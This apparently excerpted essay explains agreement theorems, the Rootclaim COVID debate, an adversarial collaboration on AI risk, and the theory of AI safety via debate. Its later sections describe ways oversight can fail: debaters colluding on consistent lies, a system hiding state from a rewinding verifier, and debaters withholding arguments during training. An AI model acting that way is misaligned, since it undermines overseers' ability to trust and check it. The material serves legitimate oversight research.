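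Weinberg wanted to treat the parts of a dispute differently, and used the plan for a supersonic airliner as an example. He thought scientists could settle by their usual methods whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The evidence that the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer was less direct, so he suggested adversary procedures for that question, in which opposing experts argue before a board and cross-examine each other. He left the decision whether to build the aircraft to politics. His proposal assumes that a board can judge a trans-scientific question better after hearing both sides. It does not require the two sides to agree, although a well-known theorem suggests that they should under certain conditions.

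### How long a conversation would agreement take?

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate of some probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

An estimate can carry a lot of information by itself. Suppose two engineers both start with a 50% chance that a bridge is unsafe, and each runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time. One now says 80% and the other 20%. Each can work out what the other's test showed, and both move to 50%. If both had said 80%, each would have learned of a second bad result and moved to 94%.

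Usually one exchange is not enough, because each new estimate gives the other person something new to think about. It seemed possible that honest people disagree simply because the conversation would take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to prove this and found the opposite. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, they will be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

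1 / (δε²)

messages. To agree within ten percentage points with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000 messages. To agree within 25 points with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64. The bound does not depend on how much the two people know.

The proof uses the average square of an estimate over all the situations that the prior allows. This average rises with knowledge. On a question with even chances, a person who knows nothing always says 0.5, so the average square is 0.25. A person who knows the answer says 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average square is 0.5. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and revises his own, the average square of his new estimate exceeds the average square of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square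 by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

Aaronson also shows that messages of two bits each are enough, with a larger constant in the bound. The computation between messages is a bigger problem. His method for people with limited computing power takes a number of steps that does not grow with how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. He concedes that this is not practical.

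Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different coin toss, and the question is whether the two results match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, even though their combined information would give them the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists an open question about when the estimate people agree on is also approximately correct.

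People in a policy dispute often need to agree on what to do rather than on a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies the case where the parties announce which action they expect to be best. It shows that this exchange can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that need little communication. Aaronson's result that short conversations can bring estimates into agreement therefore does not carry over to every form of agreement.

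### Where would a common prior come from?

Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, which turns attention back to the assumption of a common prior. People may disagree because they interpret an ambiguous sentence or weigh the same evidence differently. Aaronson points out that a common prior rules out these explanations, because it assigns a probability to every way of reading the sentence and weighing the evidence. It would also assign a probability to each curve for the effect of radiation. A common prior therefore requires agreement on how likely each possible M is, which the parties to a policy dispute have not reached.

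There is an argument that people with different priors ought to share one. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their friends or teachers. Before that influence, they had the same prior, so their present views come from the same starting point plus different experiences. Aaronson follows this reasoning, from the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, back to the moment of conception. If the difference lies in people's genes, he asks, how much confidence should anyone place in an opinion that other genes would have reversed?

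This is a good reason for humility, but it does not supply a prior. A newborn has no probabilities for the effects of a carbon tax, so tracing two people's beliefs back far enough may lead to no opinions rather than a shared one. And someone who decides that their starting point was arbitrary still has to choose another, with no agreed rule for doing so.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups in which any one member can act alone, also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Even a shared prior can be wrong. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) requires a prior that is both common and correct in its restatement of Aumann's theorem. Aaronson admits that it is difficult to prove anything about people whose priors match each other but not reality,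 since the truth may lie in a situation that they all considered almost impossible.

He also describes a test that shows how far real arguments are from the theorem. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. If the two had a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, because he would treat her opinion as evidence as good as his own. Few people start an argument expecting that, and most in her place would be pleased if Bob went up to 15%.

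### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

One public dispute came unusually close to Weinberg's adversary procedure, and the participants put numbers on their beliefs. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which applies Bayes' rule to contested questions. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who believed the virus had spread from animals at a Wuhan market, accepted the bet.

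Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the contest. The two sides chose two judges with relevant scientific training, Will van Treuren and Eric Stansifer, and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then took questions for three hours. Both judges decided for Miller.

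Alexander collected six sets of probabilities, from the two debaters, the two judges, himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The last column gives one of the likelihood ratios behind each verdict, which is each person's estimate of how many times more likely the first known cases were to appear at the market if the virus came from animals than if it came from the laboratory.

| | Final odds | Ratio for the market cases |
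|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 530 to 1 for a laboratory leak | 2 |
| Alexander | 17 to 1 against | 500 |
| Filan | 25 to 1 against | 330 |
| van Treuren (judge) | 290 to 1 against | 1,000 |
| Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 against | 2,000 |
| Miller | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 against | 4,000 |

The six estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, but that range exaggerates the disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for presenting Miller's figure as a serious estimate. It was a retort to a figure of 700 million to one that Wilf had mentioned during the debate. Without Miller's figure, the highest and lowest odds still differ by a factor of about 700,000.

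Different starting points explain little of this. All six began with odds in favour of a leak, from about 4 to 1 to 165 to 1, on the assumption that the laboratory was working on such a virus, and both judges started higher than Wilf. Their ratios for the market cases vary far more. Miller argued that a leaked virus could surface anywhere in the city, and that only about one in 10,000 residents worked at the market. Wilf replied that a crowded seafood market is not a random place, and that early clusters had also appeared in other seafood markets, where nobody suspected an animal source. Alexander answered that investigators had traced most of those outbreaks to imported frozen food or to travelling workers. Everyone accepted that the first confirmed cases were at the market, but they disagreed about the structure of M, in this case how an outbreak comes to light. Replacing only Alexander's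 ratio for the market cases with Wilf's changes Alexander's result from 17 to 1 against a leak to a 94% probability of one.

Wilf's more general complaint was that nobody should use a factor as large as 10,000 in a poorly understood field, because the argument behind it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. He had reduced his own factors for this reason, but Miller had not. Wilf (2024) argued in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* that when the judges could not decide between the sides, they arrived at something like an average, which the more extreme numbers dominated. Alexander agreed with the principle but could not see where to stop applying it. For example, someone who allows at least a 1% chance for each of 100 things that might prevent tomorrow's sunrise will conclude that the sun has only a 37% chance of rising. The judges said they had not relied on the calculations,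 and Stansifer doubted that the calculations were an appropriate way to estimate the odds.

Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a leak a higher probability than before. Alexander, who had no money at stake, went from about even odds to 90% for an animal origin. Trials also usually persuade listeners without persuading the loser. There was no known answer to check the verdicts against, so they show that Miller persuaded two careful judges but not how often such judges are right. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in his method and see whether they reached similar numbers independently. The 73 teams studying immigration did not.

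### Eight weeks on the risk from AI

The Rootclaim debaters were trying to win, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 to work out together why they disagreed. They did this in April and May 2023, so their forecasts are now mainly of interest as a record of how the dispute went.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about AI risk and the other concerned. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting world events, and two experts on the subject. The concerned group were all experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and talking to the other side, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

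The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

Aaronson's bound is less useful here than it might seem. The first two medians were 24.9 percentage points apart, so by the 25-point standard the groups agreed before anyone spoke. To tell a risk of 0.1% from one of several per cent, people need to agree within about one point, and the bound for reaching that agreement with 90% probability is 100,000 messages. Odds give a better idea of how far apart the groups are. Moving the sceptics from 0.12% to 20% would require evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The same evidence would move the concerned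 group from 20% to 98%.

The participants looked for such evidence among *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Research that reassured one group might therefore not change the other's views.

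Much of the remaining gap came from different models of how the world changes. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent competitor to be as dangerous to humans. Both are reasonable generalisations, but we can't tell from history which one applies to AI. The groups were much closer on the wider question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%.

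The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the published summary suggested that this followed from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to argue from theory. Another agreed but didn't think this justified relying on such arguments, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people with good forecasting records. The two readers disagreed about what kind of argument should count as evidence, which is also part of M.

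To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for a companion project, *Conditional Trees*. They collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of the risk. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents can often run an experiment instead of waiting for an answer, and they report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their theories, but some had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held.

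Most of the institute's own questions will have answers in 2030. By then it will be clear which group predicted the intervening years better, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much weight that should have in judging a forecast about 2100. A sceptic and a concerned participant could also disagree about how much weight to give the same scores.

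## What can a judge check with the help of two opposing debaters?

Weinberg wanted opposing experts to argue trans-scientific questions before a board. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a similar arrangement for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who use them. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that any increase in one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

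Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination in every respect, but the debate follows a single line of argument, so the debaters have to find the one that matters. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question. They did prove, however, what a judge with limited time can settle when the debaters are perfect.

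### A game with three moves

Suppose Alice claims that an ambulance station can be placed so that, whichever road a flood closes, some detour gets an ambulance to the hospital within 15 minutes. With 60 sites, 30 roads and 20 detours, there are 36,000 combinations. Alice names a site, Bob closes a road, and Alice names a detour. The judge then times that one journey.

If the claim is true, some site has a fast enough detour for every closure, so Alice can name that site and answer any closure Bob picks with a detour. If the claim is false, every site has at least one closure with no fast enough detour, so Bob can name that closure and win. As long as both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the claim is true.

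In symbols, the claim is ∃x ∀y ∃z H(x, y, z), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all" and H is the judge's verdict on one finished game. A claim with a single "there is" belongs to NP, and x is its certificate. Every extra move multiplies the number of possible games but adds only one statement to the game the judge sees. Any problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a number of moves polynomial in the length of the question. A judge who can check one finished game in polynomial time can therefore settle any PSPACE problem by watching two perfect debaters. Theorists write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE. The idea is much older than AI debate, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on "alternating" computers from 1981.

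Some PSPACE problems do not look like games. The council could use random sampling to estimate how often its clinic plan works when some of 30 roads are closed, but sampling could not show whether the plan works in just one combination more than half. A debate can settle that question, using a method that Irving and colleagues explain with prime numbers and that works the same way for roads.

Alice says that the plan works under exactly 600 million of the 1.07 billion combinations. She splits this total into 350 million with the first road open and 250 million with it closed, and the judge checks that the two add up. If the total is wrong, at least one of the parts is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong part, Alice splits it according to the second road, and they continue in this way. After 30 rounds, they reach a single combination, and Alice has said whether the plan works under it. The official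 judges that one combination, which takes half an hour. The sample of 1,060 combinations took 530 hours and left a margin of error of five percentage points.

The debaters have to do the rest of the work. Bob needs correct counts of his own to tell which part is wrong, so he has to know how the official would judge any of the billion combinations. Asking about all of them would take about 61,000 years of the official's time. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

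### Why a single prover has to see inside the question

Shamir's theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of any true PSPACE claim. The method requires the verifier to rewrite the question as a polynomial, so it seems to make the second debater unnecessary only when the verifier can do this.

Here is a small case. An ambulance gets through if road A or road B is open. Write 1 for an open road and 0 for a closed one. The rule is then the polynomial

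g(a, b) = a + b − ab,

which equals 1 if at least one road is open and 0 if both are closed. The ambulance gets through in three of the four combinations, but a dishonest prover claims that it gets through in all four.

The verifier asks for a formula in a alone that gives the total over both values of b. The true formula is a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends 2a + 1 instead. The verifier picks a number at random, say a = 7. The prover's formula gives 15 and the true one gives 8, so the prover has to defend another false claim, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 15. It sends 7 + b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. The verifier picks b = 4, and this formula gives 11. Finally, the verifier works out g(7, 4) for itself, gets −17 instead of 11, and rejects the claim.

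Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each false formula matches the true one for at most one number. If the verifier picks from a billion numbers each time, the chance that the prover's lie goes undetected is at most about two in a billion. Longer rules give curves that can cross more often, but the verifier can compensate by choosing from a larger range of numbers.

The last step requires the value of the rule when road A is 7 and road B is 4. Anyone who has the formula can calculate this, even though those numbers don't describe any real state of the roads. If the rule is instead "the official thinks the ambulance would get through", there is no formula, and the official can only consider roads that are open or closed. Experiments have the same limit, since a city can close a road and time an ambulance, but it can't set a road to 7.

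A debate never needs such values, because the judge answers only an ordinary question about one finished game. The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE therefore relativises, meaning that it still works when H includes questions to an oracle. Shamir's theorem, however, almost certainly fails with a random oracle, because according to a 1994 theorem, some PSPACE problems then can't be proved to a polynomial-time verifier by any single prover.

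### Which set-ups survive an oracle?

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws from this the general rule that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). The team offers this as a rule of thumb for verification that depends on human judgment. It does not apply where the verifier is an ordinary program, like the kernel that checks Lean proofs.

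The table gives the team's comparison of what a polynomial-time verifier needs in each case. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long. RE contains every problem whose yes answers some program would eventually confirm.

| Class | If the verifier can rewrite the question | If the question involves an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, who may be dishonest | Two competing provers |
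| NEXP | Two provers, who may be in league but can't communicate | Two competing provers, each able to question the other as an oracle |
| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

The last row is only of theoretical interest, since no computer has unlimited memory. In every row, though, using an oracle requires the provers to compete. The results in the right-hand column hold only if each prover tries to beat the other, while those in the left-hand column hold whatever the provers want. A result that relativises can still be useless in practice, for example because it requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

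### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues want to avoid assuming that one of two powerful AI systems is truthful, or that the two are equally capable. They ask when a single prover is enough even though the calculation consults an oracle.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, for calculations that query a random oracle many times, no general method lets a verifier with one prover make substantially fewer queries than the calculation itself. This holds even if the verifier and prover can exchange messages, and even if a dishonest prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

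Suppose a planner says that all 50,000 households can reach their clinic in time, and only the official can judge a trip, which takes two minutes. If one household can't, the planner can lie about that one and tell the truth about the rest. The official would have to judge 33,334 randomly chosen trips, which takes more than 1,100 hours, to have a two-thirds chance of finding it. If an opponent knows which household it is and names it, the official only has to judge that one trip.

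Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the calculations. They call a calculation *robust* if its result stays the same when up to some fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole calculation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change any entries later.
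2. The prover uses a standard method to prove that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. This step needs no oracle, because the answers are already on the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If ε is 5%, the verifier asks 40 questions. A false result requires more than 5% of the listed answers to be wrong, so the verifier has at least an 87% chance of finding a wrong one with 40 questions, and a 99% chance with 90. For a plain percentage, the council could take its own sample. The protocol is more useful when a long calculation leads from the answers to the result, because the verifier does not have to repeat that calculation.

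A newer version, in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), replaces the cryptography with a technique that works only on software. The verifier saves the AI system's state once the system has worked out its list. The verifier then asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Because the system doesn't remember the earlier questions, it can't tailor its answers to them. In a test on robust calculations that used an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, while the largest calculation used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

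It is unclear how many policy claims are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that a result that changes with a few answers means little because human judgment is error-prone, and that asking several people can make a calculation more robust. This is reasonable for a survey with thousands of answers, but the verdict on the $50 million flood barrier changed with a single number, the discount rate, and asking more people about it may only show that they disagree. The verifier also needs a description of the calculation in advance. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write one, which was Wentworth's difficulty with the refrigerator.

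They have a second protocol for oracles that are themselves polynomials of low degree. The verifier needs to ask only one question, at a random point, because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point. The owner of a database could extend it into such a polynomial, and Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE holds again if the verifier can query such an extension. A human judge would again have to answer questions about roads that are open to degree 7.

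### One bad step in a million

If a debate does have two opposed debaters, how much of it must the judge read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They prove that for a calculation of s elementary steps it is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

An elementary step here combines two bits into one. For a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits.

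The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts the calculation or points to a step he says is wrong. Naming one of a million steps takes 20 bits. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, the step's two inputs and Alice's output for it, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can always find a step that fails the judge's check, because if every step followed from its inputs and the first inputs were the real data, the final answer would be right. If Alice's calculation is correct, any step Bob names will pass.

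The judge could not manage with far fewer bits. A judge who reads 19 bits, using each to decide where to look next, can look in at most 524,287 different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on each of a million bits of data, no debate could lead this judge to some of those bits.

This suits official statistics, because statisticians publish their formulas. Suppose a statistical office announces an unemployment rate of 4.1%, and an opposition party says the office has got its sums wrong. The office's AI system lists every line of the calculation. The party's system points to line 618,204, which multiplies 1,204 by 2.5 and gives 3,100. The judge gets 3,010 on a pocket calculator, and the office loses. (A multiplication takes many elementary steps, but a judge can just as easily check the whole line.)

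The judge still takes much on trust. The formula for the unemployment rate determines who counts as unemployed, and it usually leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Even a perfect debate about the arithmetic will only confirm the rate under the definition the parties started with. The judge can look up what a respondent told the interviewer, but not whether it was true or who didn't respond to the survey. Irving and colleagues illustrate the general point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the result is never revealed.

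Alice also has to fix all her lines before Bob speaks, or she could change the one he attacks. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much such commitment can matter. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, also a program, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, but only 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit.

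Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge needs only logarithmically many bits for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. In the general case, Alice writes out the judge's reasoning step by step, and Bob points to an error in it. She can do this if the judge is a known program, but not if the judge is a person. The paper lists opaque judges and questions about human values among its open problems. Even the unemployment rate involves some human judgment, because somebody had to decide whether "I help out in my brother's shop" describes a job, and calculation can't settle a dispute about that decision.

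Two debaters can check a forecast from a long simulation by repeatedly halving the simulation, as they did with the road closures, until they disagree about a single step. This fails if the steps involve chance. In a model of an epidemic over 100 days, with a one in ten chance of a major outbreak each day, Alice could present a run with an outbreak every day. Bob cannot call any single day impossible, although the probability of the whole run is 1 in 10^100. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the run checkable, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic AI systems could learn to debate such a run. They leave the problem open.

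### What the debaters have to be like

The theorems assume that the debaters are well matched. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute, and they suggest using two copies of the same AI system. Copies are equally able, but they are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge, and some flaws may be too hard for either to find. In public disputes the sides are often unequal, for example when a ministry with 200 economists faces a small charity.

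The debaters must also want opposite things. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets the payoffs so that if the judge accepts Alice's claim with probability p, Alice gets p and Bob gets 1 − p. Within the game, they can't both gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues point out that if both were rewarded when both were honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. Debaters may also share interests outside the game. Two rival drug companies, for example, may argue fiercely about whose product is better while both keep quiet about a side effect that the products share.

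Finally, the debaters must play almost perfectly. In the 30-round debate about road closures, suppose that only one part of Alice's total is wrong at each stage, and that Bob identifies it 99% of the time. He reaches the false entry in only 74% of debates. If his accuracy falls to 95%, he reaches it in only 21%. Cross-examination is less vulnerable to such mistakes because Bob has to make only one choice, although he must search a million lines to make it well.

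Training may not produce near-perfect play. A debater might avoid some of its best arguments during training so that training does not reinforce them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires evidence that debaters are not passing up substantial reward. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI considers all current debate protocols insufficient in at least some way.

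### Two panels and one debate

The model that Li and colleagues use also assumes that both debaters and the judge consult the same oracle, which gives each question one fixed answer. This assumption matters most for policy, because real people give different answers to the same question.

Suppose a city has to choose between a bus lane that operates all day and one that operates only at rush hour. Alice recommends a plan and Bob raises the best objection to it. If she recommends the all-day lane, he says that vans can't deliver to the shops at midday. If she recommends the rush-hour lane, he says that midday buses will still be slow. Both objections are true. A panel of commuters considers the first minor and the second decisive, while a panel of shopkeepers does the reverse. So if Alice recommends the all-day lane, she wins before the commuters and loses before the shopkeepers, even though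 both panels hear the same debate. If she knows which panel she faces, she will recommend the plan it prefers.

Neither result contradicts the theorem. DEBATE = PSPACE holds for every oracle, including a panel of commuters, shopkeepers or even bigots. In each case, perfect debate produces the answer that follows from the panel's own judgments. Completeness and soundness are therefore relative to the panel, just as they were relative to the world model in the test that took one as an input.

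Drawing the panel at random from the whole city is fairer, but the verdict is still unstable. If 55% of residents would say yes to the final question, a random panel of nine would vote yes 62% of the time, and two such panels would contradict each other in 47% of debates. A much larger panel would nearly always vote yes, but its verdict would only reflect what most residents think. A majority can also share a mistake, and UK AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated.

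A debate can still narrow a dispute between the panels. If both panels accept every step up to the last question, they learn that they agree about the deliveries and the buses but differ over whether midday deliveries matter more than midday buses. The city then has to decide which panel's answer counts, and asking the debaters would only give a panel another question to answer.

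## Which arguments can a debate check when errors are hard to find?

In the debates about road closures and the unemployment rate, Bob had to find the error in Alice's case. The theorems assume he has unlimited computing power, so he can find it. Real debaters have much less, and when researchers tried debate with people, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument whose error nobody could find.

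### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions, such as problems about icebergs or a ball on a string, before human judges. They changed the rules to stop evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*. Such an argument has many steps, a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are.

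Suppose Alice claims that a new port will pay for itself and offers a forecast with 400 steps. One step is wrong, which is enough to ruin the forecast. Bob is sure the conclusion is false because nearly every similar port has lost money, but he can't find the error, so he and Alice can only disagree about whether there probably is one. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, there is a 95% chance that all of them are correct. A sound forecast would always pass this check, so a pass is only 1.05 times as likely for a sound forecast as for one with a single error, and it should hardly change the judge's mind.

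The judge can't reject every long argument either, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that had around 30 claims each with less than half written out. For many of those claims, a single error could undermine the conclusion. A dishonest Bob could say that there was probably an error somewhere, and the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to decide against him.

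They also describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

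Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have factored it. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. They found no similar way to discredit the arguments about physics.

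The problem greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. With perfect debaters, a judge can settle any PSPACE problem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in *MA*, a class much like NP except that the verifier may toss coins while checking the certificate. They think people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

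### Writing everything out, or estimating the risk

One response is to use cross-examination and have Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* work this way, and an honest debater can win them with a realistic amount of computation.

The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice is instructed to leave out studies with clear flaws, which is a matter of judgment. When she leaves one out, she also has to estimate how many people would agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. Even if a shift of one percentage point in people's answers could move the final result by at most one point, the theorem allows a margin of only about 0.17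 points, and the paper's formula gives roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. The proof isn't designed to keep that number small, but a practical version would need to settle such disputes with far fewer answers.

Length is a more basic difficulty. An AI system may reach a conclusion through a short calculation that uses concepts people lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of the argument a person could judge may be far too long for the system to write.

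Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that explore only part of an argument. In this protocol, which they first published in 2025, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that sub-claim, and eventually the judge settles a question directly. Alice therefore has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, instead of Bob having to find the error in her argument.

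Suppose Alice has ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, she breaks even on average, because she gains 0.1 points when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 points when it is false.

However, Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on any sub-claim, so Alice gains little by challenging him. The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot greatly change the probability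 of the conclusion. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't need stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. It also takes a lot of computation, as the bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten and about 10^89 for 99.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that handles the same class of arguments. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, on the number of levels d and on a limit ρ for how fragile each step may be. The debate then goes as follows:

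1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the question into sub-claims and says which are true. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her answer to the question, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
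5. Alice breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down d levels.
6. The judge answers the question they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that has written a paper in quantitative social science. One of its claims is that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of the 99 published papers meet both conditions.

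If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of picking a wrong one. If Alice had said only 50 papers qualify, a single wrong entry could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

The formal measure, *fractional block sensitivity*, extends this to any combining rule. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. Here the 66 papers each get a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get 0, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For a very large number of papers split exactly two to one, the sensitivity is about 4.

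| Papers that Alice says qualify, out of 99 | Fewest wrong entries if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a wrong entry | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Alice's list works like the scanner's file in an election audit. A narrow majority of papers takes a lot of checking, as a close election does, because a few errors could reverse the result.

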